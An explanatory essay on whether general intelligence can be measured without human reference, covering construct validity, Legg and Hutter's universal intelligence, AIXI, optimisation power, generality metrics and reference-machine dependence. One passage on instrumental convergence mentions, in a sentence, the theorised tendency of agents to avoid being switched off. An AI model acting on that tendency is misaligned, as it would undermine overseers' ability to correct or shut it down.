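# Can general intelligence be measured without reference to humans, and do capable agents converge on the same ways of predicting and planning?

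## What does the question ask, and what would answer it?

Intelligence tests began as tests of people. Psychologists choose tasks on which people differ and report the result as an IQ, which places one person relative to others and, as an article in The Conversation points out, is not an absolute measurement. A non-anthropomorphic measure of intelligence would not take its tasks, weights or scale from human abilities, so one number could describe a person, a dog, a chess program or a machine nobody has built yet. Computer scientists have proposed such measures since the 1990s, but it is much less clear that they capture any real property of the things they score.

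In *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace (2014) asked, "What is the construct validity of non-anthropomorphic intelligence measures?" The post is part of an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. In it, Grace suggested several topics for further research, nearly all from a list by Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said she had not looked into them further.

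Grace also restated the question in two ways. First, she asked whether there are "convergently instrumental prediction and planning algorithms", meaning methods useful for so many purposes that any sufficiently able agent ends up with them. For example, can we tend to get agents that predict economies well but not astronomical events? Second, she asked whether competition pushes self-modifying agents, which can change their own program, goals or learning method, towards "a specific stable attractor in general intelligence space". That space is the set of possible agents, arranged by what they can do and how well. An attractor is a design to which nearby designs return.

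Prediction and planning probably appear in the question because Bostrom defines intelligence, roughly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Means-ends reasoning is working back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. This definition is a natural starting point because it doesn't refer to people. But it combines skills that might not always occur together. For example, a system that forecasts eclipses from observations of the sky may predict very well without planning anything.

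### Agents and programs

Most of the formal work uses four basic terms. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat that reads the temperature and turns a heater on or off. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions, which for the thermostat is the room. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far, such as "heat when the temperature is below 19 degrees". *Reward* is a number the agent receives with each observation that measures how well things are going, like points in a video game.

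We can describe an agent and its environment without assuming that the agent has eyes, hands or a language. At step $t$, the agent has a history $h_t$ of past observations, rewards and actions, and its policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ to each possible action $a_t$. The environment then produces the next observation and reward with probabilities that depend on $h_t$ and $a_t$.

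The remaining ideas come from the theory of computation. A *universal Turing machine* is a computer that can run any program; a laptop with unlimited memory would be one. The *description length* of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes such a machine $U$ print $x$:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described very briefly as "print 01 half a million times", while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Theorists can therefore use description length to compare the simplicity of environments without asking people what seems simple. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence score does this, giving more weight to an agent's expected reward in environments with shorter descriptions. However, a program that is short on one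 machine may be long on another, so description length depends on the choice of *reference machine*.

### What makes a test valid

Nobody can check a new intelligence test directly against intelligence itself. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what research a test needs before publication. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), developed the committee's new idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity applies when no single outcome, such as school grades, is good enough to serve as the standard.

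Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam, but this could be because X measures academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score highest on average, and people with psychopathic personalities lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. These results support the test because a theory of anxiety predicts the correlations that appear and doesn't predict any with the last three. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that makes up such a theory a *nomological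 network*. The laws may connect constructs with one another or with things people can observe, but the network has no content unless some of them involve something observable.

Later researchers named the two halves of this pattern. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with other tests of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if they differ from tests of other constructs. ("Convergent" here describes test scores, not agents converging on a method.) Discriminant validity is harder to establish for a measure of general intelligence, because if the construct covers skill at nearly everything, it is hard to name a test that shouldn't correlate with it. Tests of memory size and raw computing speed are candidates, but even these are open to dispute.

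Cronbach and Meehl also describe how an instrument can become a better measure than the human judgement it was based on. The notion of temperature began with some objects feeling hotter than others. The height of a mercury column roughly matched that feeling, but observers agreed more closely on it, and it gave far more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points. Kinetic theory then explained why mercury expands with heat. By that stage the human sense of warmth, once the standard, was considered a poor measure of temperature, and physicists could speak of the temperature of the sun. This is about the best precedent for a non-anthropomorphic measure of intelligence, and it suggests that human tests can be a legitimate place to start. But kinetic theory describes one physical process common to everything that has a temperature, and no comparable theory of intelligence exists.

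Their other relevant example shows how a new kind of task can overturn the interpretation of a score. An investigator builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and a task on similarities correlate with one another, but reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch do not correlate with them. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, turns out to correlate strongly with the same four parts, which counts against the verbal theory. The correlations were sound, but the investigator's account of what the four parts had in common was a guess.

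In practice, testing seldom meets this standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the 1955 advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The record for AI is similar. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly weak kinds, such as an author's suggestion that the design captures what users want. Just 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, the obvious first step towards showing convergent validity.

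Removing the human reference does not fix any of these problems. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on AI testing, lists anthropomorphic assumptions and lack of construct validity as separate faults. A measure can avoid anthropomorphic assumptions and still lack construct validity entirely.

### Comparing unlike things

A measure meant for very different agents has to meet a further condition, *measurement invariance*: the test must relate to the construct in the same way in every population. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, a doctoral dissertation, explains the opposite case, bias. A test item is biased if scores still depend on group membership among individuals who have the same level of the construct. Writing $X$ for the score and $\theta$ for the level of the construct, invariance requires

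$$P(X \mid \theta, \text{group}) = P(X \mid \theta).$$

Suppose two programs plan equally well, but one processes images and the other only text. A maze shown as a picture will make the second seem worse at planning. Milder cases are common. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed demand a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Checking for invariance means comparing agents at equal $\theta$, which nobody observes directly. Psychologists testing people can rely on items that seem fair to everyone, but it is hard to think of items that would seem fair to a person, a crow and a theorem prover.

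According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. Borsboom argues in his dissertation that if correlation were enough, everything would measure everything else to some extent, and all tests would be valid. On the causal view, a researcher validating a test should study how the attribute affects the scores more than how it correlates with other attributes. Borsboom also accepts that bias has no direct bearing on validity. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high on carpet still measures weight. Validity and invariance are therefore separate requirements, and a universal intelligence test needs to meet both.

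### From one score to one method

Grace links the question about validity to the question about convergence with the phrase "in other words", but gives no argument for the link. Borsboom's requirement that variation in an attribute cause variation in test scores suggests one. If all able agents predict and plan by the same methods, then they share an attribute that varies in degree, perhaps how accurately or with how little computation they carry out those methods. Variation in that attribute would cause variation in scores on all sorts of tasks, and a single number could refer to it.

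If agents are instead good at different things, a single intelligence score is only an average. For example, if one agent scores 9 on economies and 3 on astronomy, and another scores 3 and 9, whoever sets the weights decides in advance which agent counts as more intelligent.

The argument is attractive, but the link fails in both directions.

Abilities can be correlated without relying on any shared method. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue this about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. A *latent variable* is a hidden quantity that a statistician infers from a pattern of scores, and general intelligence is the best-known example. They imagine Einstein faced with the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, perhaps remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. General intelligence describes how Einstein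 differs from other people, and is not a step in this process. Two people with the same score may well have reached it by different routes, and two people who fail the same item may fail for different reasons, one because he loses track of a pattern and the other because he cannot rotate a shape in his mind. They contrast this with temperature, where the same process produces every thermometer reading.

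They also cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, who gave each simulated individual its own statistical structure: one individual's scores varied over time along a single dimension, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers compared individuals at one moment, a model with only one or two latent variables fitted the population very well, even if most of its members had a different structure. A simple pattern across a population is therefore weak evidence about what happens within any one member. In a commentary on the evolution of general intelligence, Scott-Phillips and Barton likewise call it a statistical abstraction that supports no conclusions about cognitive processes.

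Not everyone accepts the philosophical half of this. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) replies to Weinberger's objection that a latent variable can only be a cause if it acts within each individual. If Weinberger is right, a general factor that causes scores must correspond to something at work in every agent tested, but it need not be a method. Suppose fifty agents are built on fifty different principles, and some have a thousand times the computing power of others. Most methods improve with more computation, so the agents with more computing power will tend to lead on every task. The computing power of an agent's hardware is then a single attribute that exists and causes the scores, as Borsboom requires.

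Conversely, agents can share a method and still have very uneven abilities. If one copy of a learning program receives only market prices and another only the positions of planets, the first will predict economies but not astronomical events, and the second the reverse, even though their code is identical. Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter allows for AI agents with very different skill profiles, but notes that the profiles could even out, since an agent with strong AI research skills might build itself the social skills it lacks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, an essay that rejects the idea that intelligence is one linear quantity, argues that we should expect even the most capable systems to sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures do not by themselves disprove outstanding general intelligence.

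### Three separate claims

So the 2014 question contains at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

*Scores correlate.* Agents that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, and one general factor accounts for much of the pattern. In the simplest model, agent $i$'s score on task $j$ is $x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$, where $g_i$ is the agent's level of the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the task depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. To test this, a researcher needs many agents and many tasks but doesn't need to know how the agents work. A different sample of agents or tasks may give a different result. Grace's question pairing economies and astronomy is of this kind.

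*Internal methods coincide.* This is the claim that capable agents carry out the same computations, for instance by using a model of the world to predict and compare the results of alternative actions. Scores cannot settle this, because two sorting programs can always return the same list but use different algorithms. The evidence has to come from inspecting the agents' internal workings, or from a proof that no agent could perform well without a certain component. The answer also depends on how finely a method is described. Nearly every learner adjusts its expectations to the evidence, and hardly any two share their code, so a claim of convergence is informative only if it specifies a level of description between these.

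Grace's claim about "convergently instrumental" algorithms concerns how agents predict and plan, and it is easy to confuse with a better-known claim about their goals. In writing on AI, *instrumental convergence* usually means that agents with very different final aims will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Steve Omohundro gave an early argument for this. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* uses the phrase in this sense when it raises the convergence of actors such as firms in a question about values. But agents with the same goal may use different methods. Two agents may both want money, while one searches through thousands of possible plans and the other repeats whatever worked last time. Agents with different goals may also share a method, as when two chess programs use the same search, one to win and the other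 to lose as fast as possible.

*Change leads to one design.* The claim is that agents that start out different and then modify themselves, or compete, become more alike and stay that way. Because this is a process over time, observing existing agents at a single moment can't establish it. A researcher would have to start from varied designs, watch whether the differences shrink, and then disturb the result to see whether it returns. Complete convergence would also create a problem for measurement, which the claim was supposed to help with. A general factor summarizes differences between agents. If competition brought every agent to the same design with the same resources, their scores would differ only by chance, and there would be no correlations from which to infer a general factor.

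## How can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Formal definitions of intelligence that don't refer to humans usually score what an agent achieves and leave open how it does so. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo argues that a definition favouring one species leads researchers to judge animals and machines by a standard that has little to do with their needs and surroundings. He also wants a definition to stay neutral about mechanism. He thinks many mechanisms can probably produce intelligence, though one way of organising a mind could still turn out to be necessary. A definition that required a particular mechanism would assume that capable agents converge on the same methods, instead of leaving that open to investigation.

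Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. This definition has no formula, but others have tried to quantify intelligence.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and extracted what they had in common. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a sum:

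$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length in bits. The score $\Upsilon$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions, much as trainers give a dog treats because they can't explain the goal to it. The drawback is that an agent may score badly only because it hasn't worked out what the task is.

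Legg and Hutter also cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so rewards have to shrink if the interaction never ends. Discounting future rewards at a fixed rate is more common, but it limits foresight. An agent that discounts by 5% per step has little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require looking further.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of description. The weights must be unequal because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want agents that use Occam's razor to do well on average. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives these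 four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, followed by 58.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. It could have a very long description and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including parts that don't affect the reward.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 4 and 6 bits. The table shows the rewards of three agents and their total scores.

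| Description length | Weight | Specialist in the simplest | All-rounder | Specialist in the most complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.197** | **0.016** |

In this example, the simplest environment holds 76% of the weight, so an agent that earns 1 there and 0 elsewhere beats one that earns 0.6 everywhere. The second agent would need to earn more than 0.76 in each environment to win. The formula therefore only partly captures the "wide range" in the verbal definition. The example exaggerates this effect because it gives one environment so much weight. In the full sum, the share of the weight given to the few environments with the shortest descriptions depends on the reference machine.

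Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is like the agent in the last column. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner because it can only play chess, while the learner can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. The learner keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

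They then improve the learner step by step. With a longer memory, it can discover that an environment rewards alternating between two actions. With some foresight, it can do well in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward and climbing gives none, but on the step after climbing, the agent slides down and receives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given on that step. A learner that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance. The score therefore generally rises with memory and planning, although neither is part of the definition. This is a reason to expect high scorers to converge to some extent, but only in what they can do, since many different programs could remember and look ahead.

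The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. As it gains experience, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken. If $h$ is the history, then

$$w(\mu \mid h) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(h).$$

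Suppose a 2-bit environment gave the history a probability of 0.1 and a 4-bit environment gave it 0.8. Their weights become 0.025 and 0.05, so the more complex environment, which started out four times less likely, is now twice as likely as the simpler one. This updating is Solomonoff's method of prediction, applied to an agent that acts. AIXI then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the new weights.

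Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because an action that would reveal something useful already has a higher expected long-run reward. They add that AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment, but that no agent earns more on the weighted average. AIXI comes top by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

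Nobody can compute AIXI or the score. To find $K(\mu)$, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. A longer search may find a shorter description but generally can't prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, meaning that it has no significant regularity, but statisticians still test sequences for patterns. The comparison defends the definition, but nobody can check a practical test against the true score.

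The score also ignores how much thinking an agent does before it acts. The agent and environment take turns, and the length of a turn doesn't count, so an agent that deliberates for a billion years before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

Legg and Hutter argue that their measure is valid because they started from a mainstream definition of intelligence and formalised it step by step. This supports their interpretation of the formula, but it doesn't establish construct validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, which requires predictions about how scores relate to other things. Legg and Hutter can't say where people would rank on their measure. They think people would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

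The set $E$ includes every computable way of assigning rewards within the cap, so the definition doesn't rely on human judgement about what to reward. Most of these reward schemes would interest nobody. If one environment rewards going left, another that is about as simple rewards going right, so an agent can't do well with fixed preferences and has to learn what each environment rewards.

The weights are harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a more basic assumption, that environments can be meaningfully compared and combined into one measure. Capping reward makes it possible to add scores across environments, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.5 in one is as much of an achievement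 as 0.5 in another.

People who use the score also tend to reintroduce humans as a reference point. Genewein and colleagues, whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, use it to formally ground their discussion of machine intelligence. But they define artificial general intelligence by the median person, and superintelligence by what large groups of human experts can do. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". They note that a strict version of this restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

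### How small a target the agent hits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the outcome an agent brings about and asks how few others would have been as good. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the observer ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

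$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Each additional bit of optimisation halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so an outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

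The formula uses a ranking because average utility has no fixed scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 5 or adding 3 to them doesn't change its choices, so comparing two agents' averages is meaningless. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each utility from that of the worst outcome, but this fails because adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability to the list of outcomes can make an agent's score as low as we like.

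Counting outcomes is also hard because real outcomes don't come as a list. The usual solution is a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that choosing this distribution is almost the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the default distribution has to reflect this before anyone can measure optimisation. The commenter also imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation power, although both are equally easy to press.

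The strongest objection comes from a commenter named Toby on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). In Toby's example, an agent has to output 10 million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. If the output instead has to play as a nice song, far more strings qualify and success is worth fewer bits. But writing the song seems much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can do.

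Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be harder than the second for an agent that tries strings at random without knowing why they fail. He treats "impressiveness" as a human notion that depends on how people search, and optimisation power as more basic. This answer is consistent, but it means a large number of bits is not by itself a sign of intelligence.

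Yudkowsky agrees and defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The agent must hit small targets in many domains while using few resources. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser adopts this as a working definition, stated as "optimization power divided by resources used". The definition must account for resources because natural selection, for example, produced astonishing designs but took billions of years of trial and error.

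Dividing bits by the resources used gives strange results, however. An agent that searches at random needs about 2 tries to hit a 1-bit target and about 1,024 to hit a 10-bit target. It gets 0.5 bits per try on the first and about 0.01 on the second, so the same method looks about fifty times less intelligent on the harder problem. In a related example from Yudkowsky, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably better designed.

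The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense and proposed a *production function* instead. Economists use these to describe how a factory's output depends on its labour and machinery. For an agent, the function $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ would give its output on a task for any combination of computing power, memory, data and design features. We could use it to calculate how much a small increase in one input would add to the output while the others stay fixed. For instance, two chess programs might play equally well, but only one might improve with a faster computer.

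Yudkowsky conceded that division was "very naive" but doubted that production functions would solve the problem. They work best with interchangeable goods, and information is seldom like that, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists can put different goods on one scale with market prices, but human traders set those prices. Data on what intelligence is worth in the labour market covers only differences among people. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That is easier to defend than a ratio, but it would leave many pairs of agents unranked. Hanson's function has a similar limit, since it describes performance on one task at a time and gives no way to combine tasks.

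The ranking of outcomes is the agent's own, so in principle no human preference enters. But an observer has to infer that ranking, and a careless observer can count any event as a success. If a coin lands in some jumbled sequence over 30 tosses, we could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that positing a mind with goals shorten our overall description of events, including the description of the goals. This requirement makes the result depend on description length, which in turn depends on a reference machine.

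Combining many domains also requires choosing how to weight them. In a footnote, Muehlhauser suggests averaging over a standard set of preferences and environments, perhaps with more weight on those relevant to human concerns, such as science over abstract art and the solar system over the inside of a black hole. A measure weighted this way would be intentionally anthropomorphic.

### How far success extends, and how evenly

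A single score can't separate an agent that does a wide range of simple things from one that does a few hard things. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore use two numbers. They arrange tasks by difficulty $h$ and plot $\psi(h)$, the agent's average success at each level. *Capability* $\Psi$ is the area under this curve. *Spread* $S$ measures how far the curve departs from a sharp step, where the agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it. *Generality* $\Gamma$ is the inverse of spread:

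$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Ann, Bob and Cat attempt a set of tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. Ann solves every task up to 5 and none above it. Bob solves half the tasks at every level. Cat fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it. All three have a capability of 5. Ann's spread is 0, so her generality is infinite, while Bob's spread is 5 and Cat's is about 7.1. Bob's generality is lower than Ann's because he solves some tasks and fails others that are equally difficult.

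But Bob would get the same numbers if he were guessing and right half the time. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the idea, avoids this problem by counting a task as solved only if the agent's expected success on it exceeds a threshold. A tester would need repeated trials to estimate expected success.

The main advantage of capability and generality over a general factor is that they can describe a single individual. Adding thousands of copies of one specialised program to a sample could completely change the sample's general factor. Ann's capability and generality would stay the same, provided that the difficulties come from the tasks and not from how others performed on them.

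Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, animals and machines, and often found that capability and generality did not go together. They gave 23 mazes to 496 people and found a correlation of 0.03 between capability and generality, using a version of generality that runs from −1 to 1. About 13% of the participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so the group had no dominant general factor, but some individuals were very general.

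One study compared 48 people with 12 computer systems on a test of finding missing letters in a series. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series of that type but failed on simple series of other types. On another test, however, simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and were more general.

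The correlation between capability and generality ranged from −0.32 to 0.32 in twelve of the thirteen analyses, which included orangutans, chess programs and video-game players. It was 0.92 for object recognition by people, monkeys and neural networks, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design caused this. These results are good evidence that capability and generality are separate quantities. However, many of the tests use only one kind of task. An agent can be very general across mazes and fail at everything else, so most of these figures are weak evidence about whether an agent that predicts economies would also predict astronomical events.

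A measure of intelligence would still depend on humans if it rated tasks as difficult because people fail them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to base difficulty on features of the task, such as the number of smells a rat must remember. For the letter series, they used a variant of description length that also counts a program's running time. This measure uses no human results, but it predicted fairly well which series people would find hard.

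Even without human results, more than one scale is possible. The researchers analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, measuring a flower's difficulty first by the share of its ten closest matches that belong to another species, and then by the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network under the first measure and a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method, under the second. The correlation between capability and generality changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

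Even stretching or squeezing a single difficulty scale can change the result, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledged in 2018. Suppose Dan solves 60% of tasks at every level up to 10. His capability is 6, which is higher than Ann's 5. If we replace difficulty $h$ with $\log_2(1+h)$, the tasks stay in the same order, but Ann now has about 2.6 and Dan about 2.1. To decide who is more capable, we need to know how the step from difficulty 1 to 2 compares in size with the step from 9 to 10, and we can't learn that from a ranking of tasks.

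*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) argues that neither Legg and Hutter nor Hernández-Orallo supply a concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. It offers a family of small worlds governed by combinations of rules, where difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters hold out. This makes generalisation measurable within the family, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the difficulty of two held-out rules with that of a hard maze or of remembering thirty smells.

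## Can such a measure avoid an arbitrary choice of tasks?

Universal intelligence counts every computable environment instead of a chosen set of tasks, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, which fixes each environment's description length and therefore its weight. This choice makes little difference to prediction in the long run, but it can completely reverse a ranking of agents.

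### The cost of changing machines

A universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first receives a translator. For example, a computer that only understands Lisp can run Python programs with the help of a Python interpreter written in Lisp. If the interpreter is 50,000 bits long, the shortest Lisp description of anything is at most 50,000 bits longer than the shortest Python one. A Lisp interpreter written in Python gives a limit in the other direction. So for any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$, there is a constant $c$ such that

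$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem, and Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines.

Leike and Hutter explain why this is good enough for prediction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Suppose Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s that some program generates. The number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length. Switching machines can therefore add at most that multiple of $c$ to the limit, even if the sequence goes on forever.

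With little data, the constant can still matter enormously. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine running a random program prints this record with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Müller then defines a machine that prints the record if the program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but it prints the record with a probability of more than a half.

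An intelligence score is like a predictor with no data, because its weights never change in response to evidence, even if the agents learn. If description lengths can shift by $c$ bits, each weight can rise or fall by a factor of $2^c$. One agent's score might fall by that factor while another's rises by it, so the theorem guarantees their order only if one score is more than $4^c$ times the other. For $c = 10$, that is a factor of about a million. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds a similar exponential dependence for trained predictors. The paper's average-case guarantee keeps its form on a new machine, but its constants may be large.

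The three environments from the previous section show how easily an order can change. Their descriptions were 2, 4 and 6 bits long. Suppose a second machine swaps the 2-bit and 6-bit descriptions and leaves the 4-bit one alone.

| Agent | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 1 in the first environment only | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Earns 0.6 in all three | 0.197 | 0.197 |
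| Earns 1 in the third environment only | 0.016 | 0.25 |

The agents behave as before, but their ranking has reversed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change agents' relative intelligence, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

### Machines that favour one agent

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the choice of machine can make almost the whole score depend on a single environment. For example, Hibbard's method gives a universal machine that produces chess from the one-bit program "1", so chess has a weight of 1/2. Every other environment requires a long run of zeros followed by an ordinary program. With eleven zeros, all these environments together weigh less than 1/1,000, so an agent's measured intelligence is almost exactly half its expected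 reward at chess. Deep Blue would then easily outscore a very basic learner that Legg and Hutter rank above it. Hibbard concludes that the measure can be unbiased only with some constraint on the machine.

Equal weights, which might seem fairer, are possible if the number of environments is finite. Hibbard therefore considers environments with a limited number of internal states and gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. If no environment can return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

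To see why, suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, and another is identical except that it gives 0. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it takes that action in that state, which it can do only once. Both environments count equally, so on average its choice makes no difference. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems. Hibbard adds that the physical universe meets the condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to an earlier state.

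A useful measure therefore has to favour environments where the past is a guide to the future. Hibbard suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. This makes the environments more like the physical world, which is a sensible choice but not a neutral one. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes another approach, which weights solutions equally at each level of difficulty and then combines the levels. Some agents can then be better than others in general. But if the length of a solution determines its difficulty, the result depends on the language we write solutions in.

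Leike and Hutter's results are even worse for the score, which Hutter helped invent. The two use *universal priors*, which give every computable environment a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Different reference machines produce different universal priors.

Their main construction starts with any universal prior and any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They add an environment that behaves just like the weighted mixture of all the others as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates, it receives zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. They give this environment nearly all the weight and share the rest among the original environments, so the result is still a universal prior.

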